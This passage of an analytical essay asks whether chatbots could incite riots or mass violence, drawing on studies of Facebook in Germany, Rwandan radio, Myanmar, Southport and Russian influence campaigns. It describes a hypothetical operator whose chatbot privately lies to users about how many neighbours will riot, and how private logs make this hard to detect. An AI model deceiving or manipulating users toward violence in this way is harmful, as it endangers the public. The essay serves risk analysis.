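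The team tested 11 chatbots in this way. Rice said earlier safety work had concentrated on chatbots helping with attacks and propaganda, and paid less attention to how a person's motivation develops. A test like this can identify a chatbot that encourages a user's grievance, but it can't show how many real users would become violent as a result.

### Chatbots that extremists build

Some extremists have built their own chatbots. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an early-stage project to promote Nazi ideology, which the analyst Sarah Womer discovered. Its makers apparently wanted to recruit in the United States, Germany and Argentina, and planned to combine the model with a game and cryptocurrency funding. The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute found custom chatbots that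 imitate Hitler's way of speaking and promote his genocidal ideas.

These are deliberate attempts at indoctrination, but so far they are evidence only of intent. Neither article gives figures for regular users, let alone for people the chatbots recruited. The designs also fit the scenario poorly. Anyone who opens a chatbot named after Hitler knows roughly what they will get, so its makers can't first win the trust of people who would reject the message. For a convinced neo-Nazi, the chatbot isn't even misaligned, because it gives him what he asked for, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a curious 14-year-old.

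Adapting someone else's model is easier than building one. 404 Media reports that the founder of The Base, a neo-Nazi group, told followers to use an uncensored model. The outlet had seen no evidence of what, if anything, they got from it. Analysts cited by DW found Telegram channels where extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These reports show that extremists find AI useful, which is unsurprising because most other people do too.

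The best-documented use is making pictures and videos. VOX-Pol found that far-right users make AI images of terrorists in cute or silly scenes, some of which received thousands of engagements on TikTok. Supporters of Islamic State prefer images of lions and horses, and generally avoid showing human faces for religious reasons. RUSI reports that supporters of one Islamic State affiliate objected when a sympathetic channel introduced AI newsreaders.

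Broekaret and Clarke warn against assuming that a new technology will bring mass radicalisation or violence just because extremists adopt it. Extremists built recruitment networks on social media, but people ran those networks and talked to the recruits. There is no comparable record for the chatbots that extremists have built.

### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees in Germany

Studies of older media offer much better evidence of cause and effect, although none involved chatbots. The best-known study, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021) by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017, when about a million refugees arrived. To measure hostile content, Müller and Schwarz counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They compared towns where many people used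 Facebook with similar towns where fewer did.

In a made-up example, the high-use towns have eight attacks in quiet weeks and the low-use towns have seven. In weeks with many hostile posts, they have twelve and eight. The gap grows from one attack to four, so three extra attacks are associated with the combination of hostile posts and heavy Facebook use. But the high-use towns may react more strongly to news about refugees, whatever people read on Facebook.

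Müller and Schwarz dealt with this by looking at weeks when Facebook or local internet services failed. The refugees, the news and residents' opinions didn't change, but people couldn't see the posts. In those weeks, the link between hostile posts and attacks disappeared. This is strong evidence that Facebook helped hostility turn into violence, although their measure of local Facebook use was rough, based partly on how many residents followed Nutella's page.

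An outage stops people from reading hostile posts, but it also stops them from seeing that their neighbours agree and from arranging to meet. The German study can't fully separate these effects. The distinction is crucial for chatbots because a private conversation can deliver a hostile message without putting the reader in touch with anyone else.

A study of protests in Russia suggests that connections between people may matter more. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the social network VK, which had spread faster in some cities because more of its founder's fellow students happened to come from them. Cities with more VK users had more and larger protests against the government in 2011. Yet VK seems to have increased support for the government. The researchers concluded that VK had probably increased protest by making it easier to organise, without making the public angrier.

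During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM called for the killing of Tutsis. Hills blocked its signal in some villages, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) could compare them with villages that received it. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence. They also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. So propaganda can contribute to mass killing, and people who never hear it may join in because others have. These findings may not apply to chatbots, because RTLM broadcast to everybody at once, with the government's backing, while militias were already armed.

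### Myanmar and Southport

In August 2017 militants attacked police posts in Myanmar. The army responded with killings, rapes and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where many users treated it as the whole internet. The mission called for an independent examination of how far the posts had led to violence, and did not claim to have measured this itself.

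The army's methods closely resembled the scenario. The New York Times reported in 2018 that military staff had run Facebook pages about pop stars, models and other entertainment, built large audiences, and then used the pages to spread propaganda. In September 2017 they warned Buddhists of attacks by Muslims, and told Muslims that Buddhist nationalists were preparing to move against them. Civil society groups in Myanmar said these messages had caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents.

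This is probably the nearest real precedent for the invented town, where people in each district get messages from the app saying that the other district is working against them. The operators won an audience with harmless material before turning that audience against people, and they did it without AI. But soldiers acting under orders committed most of the violence against the Rohingya, so the propaganda may have done more to make the campaign acceptable to the public than to start it.

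The riots in England in 2024 depended much more on ordinary people. On 29 July a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Social media posts gave the attacker an invented name and falsely claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but that evening a crowd attacked officers outside a mosque in the town. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to identify the suspect, who had been born in Cardiff. Some of the worst rioting came after that, including attacks on hotels housing asylum seekers.

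The false claim helped to direct the first crowd to a mosque, but the violence spread after the claim was corrected, so other factors must also have sustained it. The police inspectorate for England and Wales concluded in 2025 that the causes were complex, and mentioned deprivation, immigration policy and falling trust in the police, as well as the speed and volume of online posts. It found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned or coordinated the disorder in advance.

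Before 7 August, someone circulated a list of immigration lawyers' offices and similar targets on Telegram. Because the list was public, the police prepared for it and thousands of anti-racist demonstrators turned up that day, while few rioters did.

### Russia's 2016 campaign

Russia's Internet Research Agency had money, staff and thousands of fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with records of what they could have seen on Twitter, and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's content. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, and everybody saw far more posts from ordinary news organisations and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting.

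The result is good evidence against a large average effect, but the study, like the experiments on hostility, was too small to detect rare reactions. It also measured votes and attitudes, not violence.

The agency did try to bring hostile groups together in person. In May 2016 one of its Facebook pages advertised a protest against the "Islamisation" of Texas outside an Islamic centre in Houston, while another, which posed as a Muslim organisation, advertised a rally at the same place and time. Small groups turned up and shouted at each other, but there was no riot. The invented town's app used the same method when it recommended one public meeting to both sides.

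Schroeder and colleagues think human labour, blunt messages and slow learning limited the Russian campaign, and that language models remove those limits. They may be right about the messages, but it is less clear that better ones would have produced a riot in Houston, where the agency had no people and nothing had recently happened to make residents furious.

### What a private conversation could supply

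The three violent cases have several conditions in common, and the Russian campaign mostly lacked them.

| Condition | Germany, 2015–17 | Myanmar, 2017 | England, 2024 | Russia's 2016 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Arrival of many refugees | Attacks on police posts | Murder of three girls | An election, but no sudden shock |
| Existing grievance | Hostility to refugees | Long persecution of the Rohingya | Immigration, deprivation, distrust of police | Dislike between parties |
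| People on the ground | Individuals and small groups | The army and local mobs | Mostly local people, without central planning | Very few |
| Fast shared channel | Facebook | Facebook and its Messenger app | X, TikTok, Telegram and others | Twitter and Facebook, with Twitter exposure concentrated in few users |

Three cases of violence can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. The conditions aren't sufficient, because many towns have had an angry population, a shocking crime and a busy Facebook group without a riot.

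A chatbot can't usually supply the event that triggers unrest, because residents would soon notice that an invented murder had not happened. It could more easily supply the explanation of a real event, in the hours when few reliable facts are available. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, Wired reported that Grok and ChatGPT had wrongly linked genuine photographs of National Guard troops to Afghanistan. The errors were apparently accidental, but people were consulting chatbots about the unrest while it was happening.

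Grievances are the easiest thing to exploit. An operator could identify angry users from what they type and keep reminding them why they are angry. The experiments on petitions suggest that mobilising such people is easier than converting opponents, though signing a petition carries none of the risks of joining a riot.

Local organisation and a shared channel are harder to replace, because each chatbot user sees only one conversation. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explained why this matters with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, the next of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

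If someone whose threshold is 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost equally angry on average, and an opinion survey would not show the difference between them.

A chatbot could change this outcome by privately lying about numbers. Suppose it tells everyone in the second crowd that 50 others are certain to riot. If they all believe it, the 51 people with thresholds of 50 or less join in. The person with a threshold of 51 then sees enough rioters to join too, and the rest follow one by one. The operator has increased the riot from one person to 100 without making anybody angrier.

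In practice, many people would check social media or ring a friend before believing that 50 neighbours were going to riot, and most would refuse to take part however many others did. The operator would also need a lot of trusting users in one place. Still, the example shows that someone who controls many private conversations can coordinate people who don't know about one another. ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker were not coordinated with anyone else's in this way.

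Secrecy would give such an operator one advantage over the rioters of August 2024, whose public list of targets also alerted the police and the rioters' opponents. Covert personas, by contrast, post in public channels. Their posts can make a crowd appear to exist already, but moderators, journalists and the police can see them too.

### Would anyone notice?

Investigators have not found that a chatbot helped cause any of the collective violence described above, most of which happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chatbots could have contributed to more recent unrest without investigators noticing, because private conversations are hard to examine.

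The Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it can be to get chat logs released after an attack. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI and Altman fought to keep the logs secret. The order to make them public, which Global News also covers in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, came almost ten months after the attack. It took that long even though investigators knew who the attacker was, a large company had kept the conversations, and the plaintiffs had lawyers to demand them.

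After a riot, investigators might have several hundred suspects and no reason to ask which app the suspects had used to find out about the meeting. A small provider running an open-weight model could delete its records or never keep any. Suspects' phones might hold copies, but each conversation could look harmless on its own, especially if everything in it was true. Investigators would see the pattern only if they compared the northerners' conversations with the southerners'.

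Even a complete set of conversations would not show whether the app caused the violence, since angry people may seek out an app that agrees with them. Researchers could use the German method to test this. If the app had failed for a day during a week of disturbances, they could check whether the difference in violence between neighbourhoods with many users and those with few shrank during the outage. They would need to know where the app's users lived, which perhaps only the provider would know.
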